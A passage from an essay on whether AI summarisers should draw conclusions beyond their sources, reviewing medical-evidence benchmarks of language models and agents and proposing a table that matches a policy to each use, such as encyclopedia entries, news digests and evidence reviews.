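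Later studies used conclusions from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 284 of these conclusions. The models had to classify a treatment's effect as higher, lower, no different, uncertain or impossible to judge from the data. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62% of the time. Models tended to avoid "uncertain", and they still relied too much on weak studies even when the prompt told them to grade the evidence.

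DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study on its own supported the reviewers' answer, but 41% of the time when none did. The second group is especially relevant because the correct conclusion emerges only from the studies as a whole. The real gap is probably smaller, because the researchers used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide what each study showed, and a study it misread would count as disagreeing.

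Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, found that the best model averaged only 3.17 out of 5 when writing conclusions from study abstracts. When they reversed the claims in the abstracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 3.16 to 1.01 because it drew a coherent but false conclusion from them. That is a serious fault in a medical reviewer, but a model told to report only its sources should repeat their claims, and Zahraei and colleagues penalised models that did not. A specification therefore has to state whether the model should report its sources or judge them.

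The most recent results are better but still poor. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that searched the web to answer questions from Cochrane reviews, with the reviews blocked. The score combined how accurate the agents' conclusions were with how much of the reviewers' conclusion they covered. The best agent in the main test scored 0.337 out of 1, and a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95.

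The scoring is strict, since a true statement that isn't in the review lowers the result. Outright contradictions are harder to excuse. Depending on the system, between 45% and 84% of the conclusions in the main test contained at least one. The researchers also read 20 logs of the agents' work. In 18, the agent made a mistake in drawing its conclusion, for example by overstating very uncertain evidence. Only six showed mistakes in finding or choosing sources.

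Models do much better with one paper at a time. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts at extracting and appraising evidence from individual papers on microbes and cancer, although the models still needed to improve at identifying contradictions. It would be sensible for models to extract the findings and for experts to combine them.

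### The strict view and the permissive view

Defenders of a strict rule can argue that readers can't check an inference they can't see, as they could a statement. Someone who doubts that the closures harmed reading, for instance, can't find out which other explanations, if any, the model took into account. Leaving out a conclusion also does less damage than getting it wrong, because readers who have the facts can still draw their own. The medical results strengthen this argument, since models often reached the wrong conclusion even when given the right studies.

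The argument for allowing conclusions is that a list of facts can leave a reader's question unanswered. Suppose someone in Aldmere asks whether they can get to Stonebridge Hospital by bus on a Sunday. One timetable shows that every bus from Aldmere now runs only to Marfield, and another shows that the bus from Marfield to the hospital doesn't run on Sundays. A summary that only reports what each timetable shows leaves the person to work out the answer.

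Leaving out a conclusion can also mislead. If a trial with 40 patients found that a drug worked and a trial with 4,000 found that it didn't, the summary "one trial found a benefit and another found none" makes the evidence sound evenly divided. A strict summariser can and should add the numbers of patients, but many readers don't know how much weight to give them, so readers can't always draw the conclusion themselves.

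The strict argument is most convincing against hidden conclusions and much weaker when the summary labels the conclusion and shows its premises. The permissive argument is strongest when the reader has asked a question and could repeat the steps to the answer, as with the buses, or when there is an established way to weigh the evidence, as with trials. Neither condition holds when a summary includes an unrequested causal explanation of Aldmere's reading results. A reasonable default is therefore to forbid hidden conclusions everywhere and allow labelled ones where readers have asked for a judgment.

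### Matching the choice to the use

| Use | Choice | Suggested method | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | Prevent | Select claims first, then have a person read every sentence that joins two | Neighbouring sentences imply a link |
| News digest | Prevent, but report conclusions that named sources draw | Select claims first and include conflicting accounts | Short items lose qualifications |
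| Evidence review | Allow | Models extract findings, and experts combine them by a method chosen in advance | The conclusion overstates weak evidence |
| Answer to a direct question | Allow with a label | Answer first, then give the premises and assumptions | Readers ignore the label |

An encyclopedia entry may stay in use for years, so the extra computing and human reading are easy to justify. Wikipedia's guideline rules out model-written articles, but other reference works could use this method.

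A news digest allows less time and space. It should keep unrelated stories apart, and when a newspaper has argued that one event caused another, the digest should name the newspaper. Deleting sentences that fail a check works poorly here, because in a four-sentence digest the deleted sentence may be one that explains the others.

For an evidence review, the specifier can use DeYoung and colleagues' tests. If a model's draft conclusion changes when someone shuffles the order of the studies, the reviewers shouldn't rely on it. Reviewers should also be free to conclude that the evidence is uncertain, an answer that models tend to avoid.

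The right answer to a direct question depends on how the question is worded. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Copying that name is faithful to the passage but wrong if the question is who holds the office now, though it is right if the question is who held it according to the passage.

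The person asking about Sunday buses should get "probably not", followed by the two timetable facts and the assumption that there is no other route from Marfield. If someone asks whether the library closures set back children's reading, the system should say that neither report addresses this, give the dates and results, and explain what evidence would help, such as results from similar towns that kept their libraries.
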